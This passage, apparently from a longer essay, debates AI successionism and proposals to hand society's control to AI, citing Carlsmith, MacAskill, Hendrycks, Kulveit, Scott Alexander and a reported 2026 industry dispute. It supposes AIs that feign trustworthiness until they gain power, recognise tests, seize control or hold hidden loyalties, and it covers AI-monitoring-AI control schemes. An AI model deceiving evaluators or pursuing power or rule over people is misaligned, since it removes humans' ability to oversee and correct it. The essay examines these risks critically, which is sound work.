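Nobody has run an experiment like that, but several AI safety researchers have tried to answer the argument. Some accept a low opinion of humans but deny that this is a reason to favour AI. Others defend humanity, or say that even people who want AI to succeed us have no reason to hurry.

### Distrusting humans as well as AI

Joe Carlsmith's essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024) examines an attitude he calls deep atheism, which he describes in *Deep atheism and AI risk* as a fundamental mistrust of nature. This mistrust extends to intelligence, because a mind can become more intelligent without becoming kinder, just as a chess program can get better at chess without developing any concern for the poor.

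Many people who fear that AI with slightly different values could ruin the future want humans to stay in control. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why their mistrust should stop at AI, since by the same reasoning other people's values could ruin the future too.

Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander to show how people who agree about everyday choices could want very different universes. Any train from Balboa Park in San Francisco will get you to West Oakland, but after that one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity, though their ideal universes may have little in common. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of people enjoying perfect experiences inside machines, an outcome Yudkowsky counts among the ways to lose everything of value.

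Humans might agree on values after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that you can trust only your present self, because even a good book or indigestion might change your values slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks we should be wary of judging people or AIs by the universe they would create as dictators. We live peacefully beside neighbours whose ideal universe might appal us, partly because none of them can impose it. He therefore thinks much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power.

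Someone who doubts humanity can still resist AI takeover because rulers whom nobody can check are dangerous, even if she doesn't think humans are better than AIs. But Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among AIs would not be enough. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted drawing pins might hold each other in check after all the humans were dead. Those with good values need enough power to protect themselves, though they don't need to rule.

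One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay that opens with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* thought that this fear of agents with different values would apply equally to new people, since every birth slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few of us, the commenter argued, would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of eight billion. The commenter expected to do just as well among billions of AIs roughly as capable as people, if they joined our culture and weren't warlike. Another replied that society depends on most people refusing to steal or kill even when they could get away with it, and that the results would be terrible if 90% of people lacked that restraint. The first answered that even selfish people obey the law and tell the truth, because they will need others to trust them later.

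That is true only while they need others. Population growth adds people who are about as weak as the rest of us, whereas an AI able to seize the world could do without our trust. The commenter's peaceful AIs are a reason to welcome some kinds of AI, but they offer little reassurance about takeover.

Fear of AI can also lead people to trust humans with too much power. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith discusses Alexander's fear that competition will destroy what people value, because those who sacrifice it for power tend to win. Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener" who would look after human values throughout the universe, though he admits that central control risks producing a Stalin. Yudkowsky has argued that someone may have to use AI to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. He illustrates the power required with the example of destroying all the world's advanced computer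 chips, though he says he doesn't advocate this. Anyone who could do that could do much else, so some doubt about humans is useful here.

### Being gentle without being eaten

Carlsmith wants people to treat AI systems decently, but the series opens with the cautionary story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to be gentle with grizzly bears until one ate him. In an October 2024 lecture on the series, Carlsmith says AIs may deserve respect and still be alien enough to kill us brutally.

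In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith distinguishes two fears to explain how people could be decent and still stay on guard. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain influence and use the future for things we consider worthless.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they stack boxes of paperclips in their backyards. A liberal society would have no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. They also work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and they become the most powerful group on Earth by honest means. Most of the galaxies would then become paperclips, though everyone else would have plenty of room to live as they like. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, which doesn't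 justify the force that people may use against an invader.

People can defend themselves against a violent AI without first showing that their values are better, just as a family can lock out a burglar without being especially virtuous. This argument helps less with gradual disempowerment, where AIs might gain influence through lawful sales and contracts. Anyone who objects to that has to show that people never really agreed to the overall result, or that the result itself is bad.

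### Making a human future better

Other researchers respond to doubts about human rule by trying to improve human rule. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought study how a small group could use AI to seize power. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused orders, but obedient AI could replace them. Possible safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties and preventing any one person from having sole access to the most capable systems.

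Some safeguards against people using AI to seize power would also make AI takeover less likely. An audit that can find a model's hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find hidden goals of the model's own. But the two aims can conflict. Moving all advanced AI into one closely guarded project might make the AI easier to control while giving the project's directors enormous power.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader case in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought. He separates the chance that we survive from how good the future will be if we do. Roughly,

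V = S × F,

where V is the expected value of the future, S is the chance of survival, and F is the value of a future in which we survive. V and F are percentages of the best future we could achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, V is 8%. Making survival certain would raise V to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The possible gain from a better future is 72 points, 36 times the possible gain from safety.

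MacAskill thinks the best futures are a narrow target, because even a rich and peaceful civilisation could lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. He therefore has serious doubts about where human values will lead, and those doubts give him more work to do.

The size of the possible gain doesn't show how easy it is to achieve. Raising S from 80% to 88% has the same effect as raising F from 10% to 11%, since either takes V to 8.8%. So the case for moving from safety to better futures depends on which number is easier to improve. Few people have tried to improve F, so there may be easy gains left, but there is also little evidence about what works.

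The formula doesn't support indifference either. Each extra percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points to V when F is 10%, and would add 0.5 if F rose to 50%. People who expect to make the future much better should therefore care more about survival. Under the formula, someone who believes that F is low and can't be improved has much less reason to care about it.

### What would a delay cost?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) responds to people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. He finds their view alarming, but argues that even they should want to go slowly. He says they would lose at most "a few colonized galaxies per year" by slowing down, while a mistake made in haste could ruin everything.

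If ten billion galaxies are within reach and each year of delay puts five of them out of reach, waiting ten years would lose 50 galaxies, or one in 200 million. The wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of ruining the future by more than one in 200 million, a condition that is very easy to meet.

But a delay may lose more through the risk that civilisation could collapse in a nuclear war or a pandemic while it waited than through lost galaxies. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a permanent disaster that advanced AI would have prevented, a ten-year delay reduces the expected value of the future by about 1%, roughly two million times the loss from the galaxies. The delay would then be justified only if it made AI a good deal safer. Even so, a successionist who thinks there is a 20% chance that haste will produce the wrong successor should accept a ten-year delay that would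 cut this to 15%.

The argument works best on people like Faggella, who insist on a worthy successor. Verdon, who asks only for greater intelligence, has less to lose from haste, because a highly intelligent AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips might satisfy him.

Hendrycks adds that a race would affect what kind of successor we got. Companies and armies under pressure to win will tend to adopt the AIs that get results, including by deceiving people and gaining power, and those AIs will be the ones copied. The AIs could also end up in endless arms races and suffer for it, so unrestrained competition might be bad for our supposed heirs too.

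Hendrycks also doesn't think AIs would necessarily outgrow this by becoming wiser. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans when AIs apply them, and that AIs choose to act on. Each of these conditions might hold, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, or building any that can suffer. Carlsmith is more welcoming, and thinks peaceful AIs whose interests matter morally should probably have some influence if we already share the world with them.

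People who count the lives lost to delay have a stronger objection to slowing down. The LessWrong commenter who defended population growth expected to die without rapid technological progress in the coming decades. Bostrom's daily death toll adds up to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would have saved them all, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points to save lives overall. That threshold is much harder to meet than the one about galaxies, though safety research might still meet it when the risk is high. The commenter would probably support slowing down if the chance of extinction were above 90%, but thought it was lower.

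Successionists can't easily make this objection, because it is hard to argue for speed on behalf of people alive today while being willing to let humanity disappear for the sake of a greater civilisation.

### A positive case for humanity

Kulveit believes people need "smart, viable pro-human ideologies". He warns against basing them on claims about what AI can't do, which further progress will refute, or on flat denials that AI could matter morally. An appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests some better arguments.

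Kulveit's most useful point is about a common bait and switch that philosophers call a motte-and-bailey argument. Someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has gone. Here the bold claim is that the succession we will get if we do nothing is good, and the modest claim is that some form of succession might one day be good. One commenter summarized the difference as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". A reader could accept the modest claim and still oppose every AI company's current plans.

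Kulveit also replies to people who find humans foolish. He argues that individuals could become much wiser, and that humanity as a whole has even more room to improve. If a wiser humanity chose to hand over power after long thought, that would be very different from losing it through blind competition.

But this reply risks making the same switch in the other direction. Even if humanity could become wise, the people who control advanced AI might not be. It is safer to argue only that humans might improve, and that a takeover would probably end their chance to decide for themselves.

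One commenter thought Kulveit had conceded too much, because successionists could agree that a handover might come later and say we should start preparing for it. The commenter also guessed that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away, even if humans were as clever as they could ever be. That may well be true, but people who defend humanity don't have to settle what everyone should want in a thousand years. They can leave that to the people alive then, as long as nobody takes the choice away from them first.

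Some of Kulveit's other arguments concern who has the right to decide. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. He also says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. This argument is weaker, because our ancestors also wanted us to keep their religions and obey their kings, and we don't usually feel bound by those wishes.

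He is more persuasive about growing sympathy for AI. Some personas of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, though few people would want GPT-4o to run the world. More capable systems will be better at winning people over, whether or not they deserve it. Growing support for AI rule would therefore be poor evidence that AI rule is a good idea. It would also be poor evidence that AIs don't matter morally, since a being that manipulates us could still be able to suffer.

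One commenter doubted that catchy phrases were the best defence. Nobody advertises bread as free of anthrax, because people already trust the institutions that keep it safe. Working institutions may be a better argument for human rule than anything in an appendix, although many doubters complain that institutions fail.

### Should anyone discourage the argument because of its effects?

In his lecture, Carlsmith calls it a mistake to conclude that a claim is false because it could justify something frightening, as people often do. He would like there to be a perfectly good God underneath everything, but wanting it doesn't make it true. Similarly, if human rule would be no better than AI rule, that would remain true even if hearing it made many safety researchers give up.

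Others may keep quiet. A commenter in the LessWrong thread reported that several prominent people had privately said they expected human values to conflict even after careful reflection, but wouldn't say so in public because they thought it unwise to remind allies that they may become rivals. This is one anonymous person's account, but the motive is easy to understand. Carlsmith does ask whose values should prevail, though he grants that the question can be divisive and encourage a race, and that the answer won't matter if everyone is dead.

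The strongest reason for silence is that a few people at the right company could do great harm if the argument persuaded them, and a reply might reach them too late. Biologists sometimes withhold instructions for making a dangerous virus, and hardly anyone considers them dishonest. But unlike a virus, an argument has to convince people, so a good reply can weaken it.

Refusing to discuss the argument would also do harm. Barnett, Shiller and others have already published versions of it, so if safety researchers stayed silent, readers would hear about it mainly from people who like it. Researchers would also lose credibility, because if they would defend human control in public whatever they believed in private, listeners would learn nothing from that defence. These harms are fairly certain, whereas there is little evidence that the argument weakens anyone's resolve.

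Honest researchers can still choose which ideas to promote. A foundation could refuse to fund a film arguing that humans don't deserve the future, and still fund a philosopher studying whether an AI civilisation would have any value. A speaker who tells engineers about human cruelty could add that an AI takeover might kill their families. But she can't honestly call the argument refuted when she privately thinks it may be right, or deny her doubts when a legislator asks about them.

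Ngo told Kulveit he would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of why successionism in particular spreads. That order seems sensible for similar discussions.

People can also take precautions while leaving the question open. Christiano, for instance, wanted people to study the value of unaligned AI but still preferred aligned AI. A takeover, unlike a philosopher's mistaken essay about AI successors, may be impossible to correct.

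## Is choosing to hand control to AI a form of complacency?

Some people who work to prevent an AI takeover hope that humans will one day choose to give a trusted AI lasting authority over society. Supporters call this handover, and critics often call it handoverism. Teslo found the idea "alarmingly common" in San Francisco, even among people who devote their working lives to humanity's survival.

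The best-known defence of handing control to AI is *Against Against Handover*, which Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his distinction between handover and successionism. Successionists want AI to rule even if it overrides human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think AIs that shared those interests might serve them better than human rulers do. Humans would survive, and the AIs would look after them. Alexander finds this plausible, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

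Handover differs from takeover because humans agree to it, but some humans might agree when others don't. Suppose the board of an AI company decides that its latest model is wiser than any government and lets it take charge. Since most humans never agreed, this would be a takeover that the board helped carry out. Most Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll rejected AI rule. If people elsewhere feel the same way, any handover in the next few years would also be a takeover, unless a lot of people changed their minds first.

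### The state as a service provider

Alexander treats the state as a service provider. On this view, a government should be judged by how well it keeps the peace, settles disputes and looks after people who need help. If an AI could do these things much better, there would be a case for automating government like any other service.

His essay describes five arrangements, which run from limited guardianship to unlimited authority:

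1. **Kemalist AI.** The name refers to Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times removed elected governments.
2. **President Claude.** The name suggests an AI in the top executive job.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** The name suggests many benevolent AIs deciding together.
4. **Night Watchman.** Libertarians use this term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud.
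5. **God.** People would build a godlike AI, "determine to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

Teslo understands Alexander to favour the last of these, though she isn't certain.

The more modest arrangements may still give an AI a lot of power. A guardian that steps in only during emergencies also decides what counts as an emergency, and Turkey's generals sometimes treated an elected government as one. A night watchman for the whole world would have to be stronger than any army, even if it had few duties. An AI president might have a fixed term, but someone would have to be able to remove it when the term ended. In each case, the limits would hold only if the AI respected them or people could enforce them.

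A low opinion of human government makes handover more attractive, but supporters of handover don't need the parity claim. They compare human rulers with an AI that people have checked and found trustworthy, whereas the parity claim is about AIs that seize power. Critics of the parity claim object that it compares real humans with an idealised AI. This objection is weaker against Alexander, because he treats the ideal as a condition an AI must meet before anyone gives it power. His argument depends on people being able to tell when an AI has met that condition.

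### How would anyone know that an AI was benevolent?

Teslo says it is unclear how anyone could determine whether an AI can be trusted with power. An AI that wanted power for bad reasons would have a strong incentive to behave well until it had that power. Tests of today's models already face a version of this problem, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. The incentive to deceive would be greater if passing the test meant gaining control of the world.

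Axios reports that supporters of giving AI more authority point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical.

But engineers can count self-driving cars' crashes over millions of journeys and recall a faulty model, whereas nobody can test an AI president on a thousand Earths. A good record in smaller jobs would show that an AI was skilful and would be some evidence that it was honest, but no small job offers the chance to keep power forever. The passenger in a self-driving car also chooses where to go, while a ruler with the authority of Alexander's "God" would choose the destination too.

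Some invented figures show when waiting for more proof is worthwhile. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, human rule 40, rule by a trustworthy AI 80, and rule by an AI that only seemed trustworthy 5. People could hand over control now, never hand it over, or first spend ten years on research that would reveal whether the AI was trustworthy. The delay would reduce the value of the future by 2 points, partly because people would die of diseases that the AI could have cured.

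| Chance that the AI is trustworthy | Never hand over | Hand over now | Wait, then hand over only if it is trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40 | 35 | 54 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| 90% | 40 | 72.5 | 74 |
| 99% | 40 | 79 | 78 |

If *p* is the chance that the AI is trustworthy, handing over now is worth

80p + 5(1 − p),

which is better than human rule once *p* passes about 47%. But waiting is better still until *p* passes about 94%. So a person who thought an AI was probably trustworthy, and would choose its rule over permanent human rule, should usually want to go on checking.

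This assumes that research can settle the question and that people have time to wait for it. If no research could help people tell a trustworthy AI from a good imitation, waiting would lose 2 points for no benefit. Waiting is also less attractive if somebody else might lose control of a dangerous AI in the meantime. For a person who is 60% confident, handing over now would be about as good as waiting if there were a 20% chance of such a takeover and the resulting future were worth 5. The case for a hasty handover therefore depends largely on there being a race that nobody can stop.

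Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that even endless research would help, because he thinks perfect alignment is impossible. Zhou, a writer who says he is not an AI expert, sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control. If so, there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. He also rejects the idea that an AI could work out what we would want if we were wiser, because he thinks nobody has one consistent answer for it to find.

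A supporter of handover can reply that a ruler doesn't have to be perfect, since no government carries out everyone's will and some are still much better than others. Zhou's point about permanence is stronger. He thinks a lasting peace among these wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject their own disempowerment. Someone who loses an election can try again in a few years, but someone whose idea of a good life loses in an AI's final settlement might never get another chance. This counts heavily against an AI told to arrange the world as it sees fit, and much less against one that people could replace.

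### Governing well and governing yourself

Much of Teslo's case against handover would stand even if the AI were benevolent, because the promised utopia looks to her more like a dystopia. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a world run by AI, or when most of humanity would get to agree to it. Supporters of handover take it almost for granted that AI will permanently displace human labour, but she has heard hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, and even their relationships seem uncertain to her.

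The idea of the state as a service provider doesn't really answer her. Customers can usually change provider, but people who give an AI lasting authority might never be able to choose another. People also want more from politics than good service. If a village votes to keep an old bridge that an AI planner would have replaced, and the decision turns out to be expensive, the villagers may regret the vote and still be glad that the choice was theirs.

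A permanent handover to AI would take power from ordinary people, though someone might reply that they have so little already that they would hardly notice. One vote among a hundred million almost never decides anything, but the voters together can remove a government. Politicians know this, so each voter benefits from a power that none of them holds alone. Their children would lose it too, without having had a vote on the handover.

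Zhou wrote his essay shortly before the birth of his daughter, who he fears will grow up in a future designed by someone else. He wants his refusal on record: "I do not consent." One person's refusal can't settle the matter, since laws also bind people who voted against them. But people who lose a vote can campaign to repeal an ordinary law, so a decision to give up that ability should need much wider agreement. Zhou would say that no majority is large enough, because he thinks there is "no good outcome when anyone takes absolute power". He applies this to human rulers too, so his low opinion of people who seek power makes him more opposed to AI rule.

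He also worries about how often he recognises Claude's style in conference slides, videos and pitches from supposedly serious people. He thinks one voice has replaced many individual ones, and he doesn't want to outsource his own thinking, or his society's, to a machine. Letting an AI write your slides gives it no authority over you, and you can stop whenever you like. But people who let AI do more and more of their thinking may find it harder to judge whether to give it power, or to take that power back.

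### The dispute of November 2026

This argument had mostly taken place among people close to AI development until Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke about it at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accepted this future because they shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good. He urged his audience to reject the idea.

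Ball (2026) turned the lecture into *The Silent Consensus*, an essay about where AI might lead in the long run and how people can keep control of their institutions. It appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November as his own view rather than the company's. Teslo had published her essay a week earlier, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had then urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism".

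On 25 November, Axios cited people familiar with internal discussions in reporting that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. It also described an old slide, made public in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

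The same report quoted leaders of rival companies defending human agency. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Axios that belief in an eventual handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though people didn't always think the handover would be good.

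Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. He said a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said a ruler's greater efficiency wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its reporting.

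In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) explains that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do a particular job from start to finish. Amodei opposes the first but thinks the second is often desirable, for example when an AI drives a car or designs a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

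The distinction between governing and doing a job is clear at the extremes, but some of Amodei's earlier examples, several of which Axios lists, fall between them. He has said that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. In 2024 he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. An AI that decided everyone's income would do much of what governments do. But he presented this as one possibility, and he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

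Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz found that it matched Amodei's other public statements. He dated the slide to 2023 and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams didn't believe the denial. He argued that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and pointed to much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, talked about a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, and describes him as expecting one. But Brown could expect a handoff without wanting it, and Amodei could disagree with him.

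Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on whether Amodei was sincere. He argued that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would if given the chance. If he is right, the objection also applies to Altman and Wang, whose companies are building similar machines.

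All sides had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had become a public company the week before, and its rivals stood to gain if it looked like the company that wanted AI to rule. Mowshowitz thought the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios report was largely code for a line that OpenAI often puts out. Axios also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, which they feared was feeding a public backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

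The public positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem. At a conference in November, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei says he opposes handing over government. The evidence that many Anthropic staff feel differently comes from unnamed people, so we can't tell from it how many do, and Teslo's estimate of support in the wider field is a guess. Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher, denied that the consensus Ball described exists and said he doesn't hold the view himself.

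### Do the companies have another plan?

Rejecting a handover is easier than explaining how people would stay in charge of machines much cleverer than they are. In Mowshowitz's view, "The Plan is No Plan." When companies know a handover is unwanted, he says, they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the details together. He thinks every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence, would either be worse or soon fail.

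One of the more developed alternatives Mowshowitz discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Well-behaved systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His approach would need a limit on how fast AI advances, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praised the proposal but saw it as further proof that nobody has a plan.

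A handover could also happen without anyone wanting or choosing it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that embracing advanced AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goal. This resembles the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in remarks that Castro reports, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters might then keep all their current legal powers but not know how to use them.

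If AI systems design their successors inside a company with little supervision, people might lose control before anyone debates an AI president. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns about this kind of handoff and wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. Someone who opposes handing control to AI but pays attention only to constitutions could miss this handoff.

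### When is handover complacent?

People who support handing control to AI are complacent only if they do less to prevent a takeover than their own beliefs justify. Whether they are depends on why they support the handover.

Someone who would give an AI power only after people had good evidence that it was trustworthy, and had agreed to the change, isn't complacent. She has more reason than most to check whether an AI is trustworthy and to prevent a takeover, because a takeover would put an unchecked AI in charge before people could choose a better one. She may still be wrong to want AI rule, for the reasons Teslo and Zhou give, but that is a disagreement about what makes a good future. She would become complacent if she lowered her standard of proof because checking was slow or difficult.

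The lab employee who told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence saw rule by a benevolent AI as the least bad outcome left. If he believes this, it makes sense for him to try to make the AI benevolent, and he is complacent only if he neglects that work. But people who are resigned to AI takeover often hold inconsistent beliefs. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. Someone who believes that a government could stop the race, and that stopping would be much safer, has good reason to support government action publicly. If he stays silent, he is doing less than his beliefs justify, even if he fears for his job.

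Ball's "silent consensus" may keep some people in this position. If everyone in an office privately dislikes the idea of AI rule but assumes the others have accepted it, nobody objects, and each person takes the silence as further proof that AI rule is inevitable. Even a few people speaking up could change what the rest think is possible.

Someone who thinks there is little point in worrying about takeover now, because AI will rule in the end and might rule well, best fits the definition of complacency. A good handover depends on people being able to build an AI that deserves power and to recognise that it does, and researchers can't yet do either reliably. A foundation director who knows this, but still cuts funding for tests that look for hidden motives because "we'll be handing over anyway", has dropped work that her own hope of a good handover depends on. If she sincerely believed that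 today's models already deserved power, she would be mistaken rather than complacent.

AI companies are harder to judge. If Mowshowitz is right that most of their leaders know handover is not a good solution and have no better one, the companies should be working hard to find one or to make a slowdown possible. Some spend heavily on safety and have called for greater caution. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous they privately think their course is and how much they believe they could change it.
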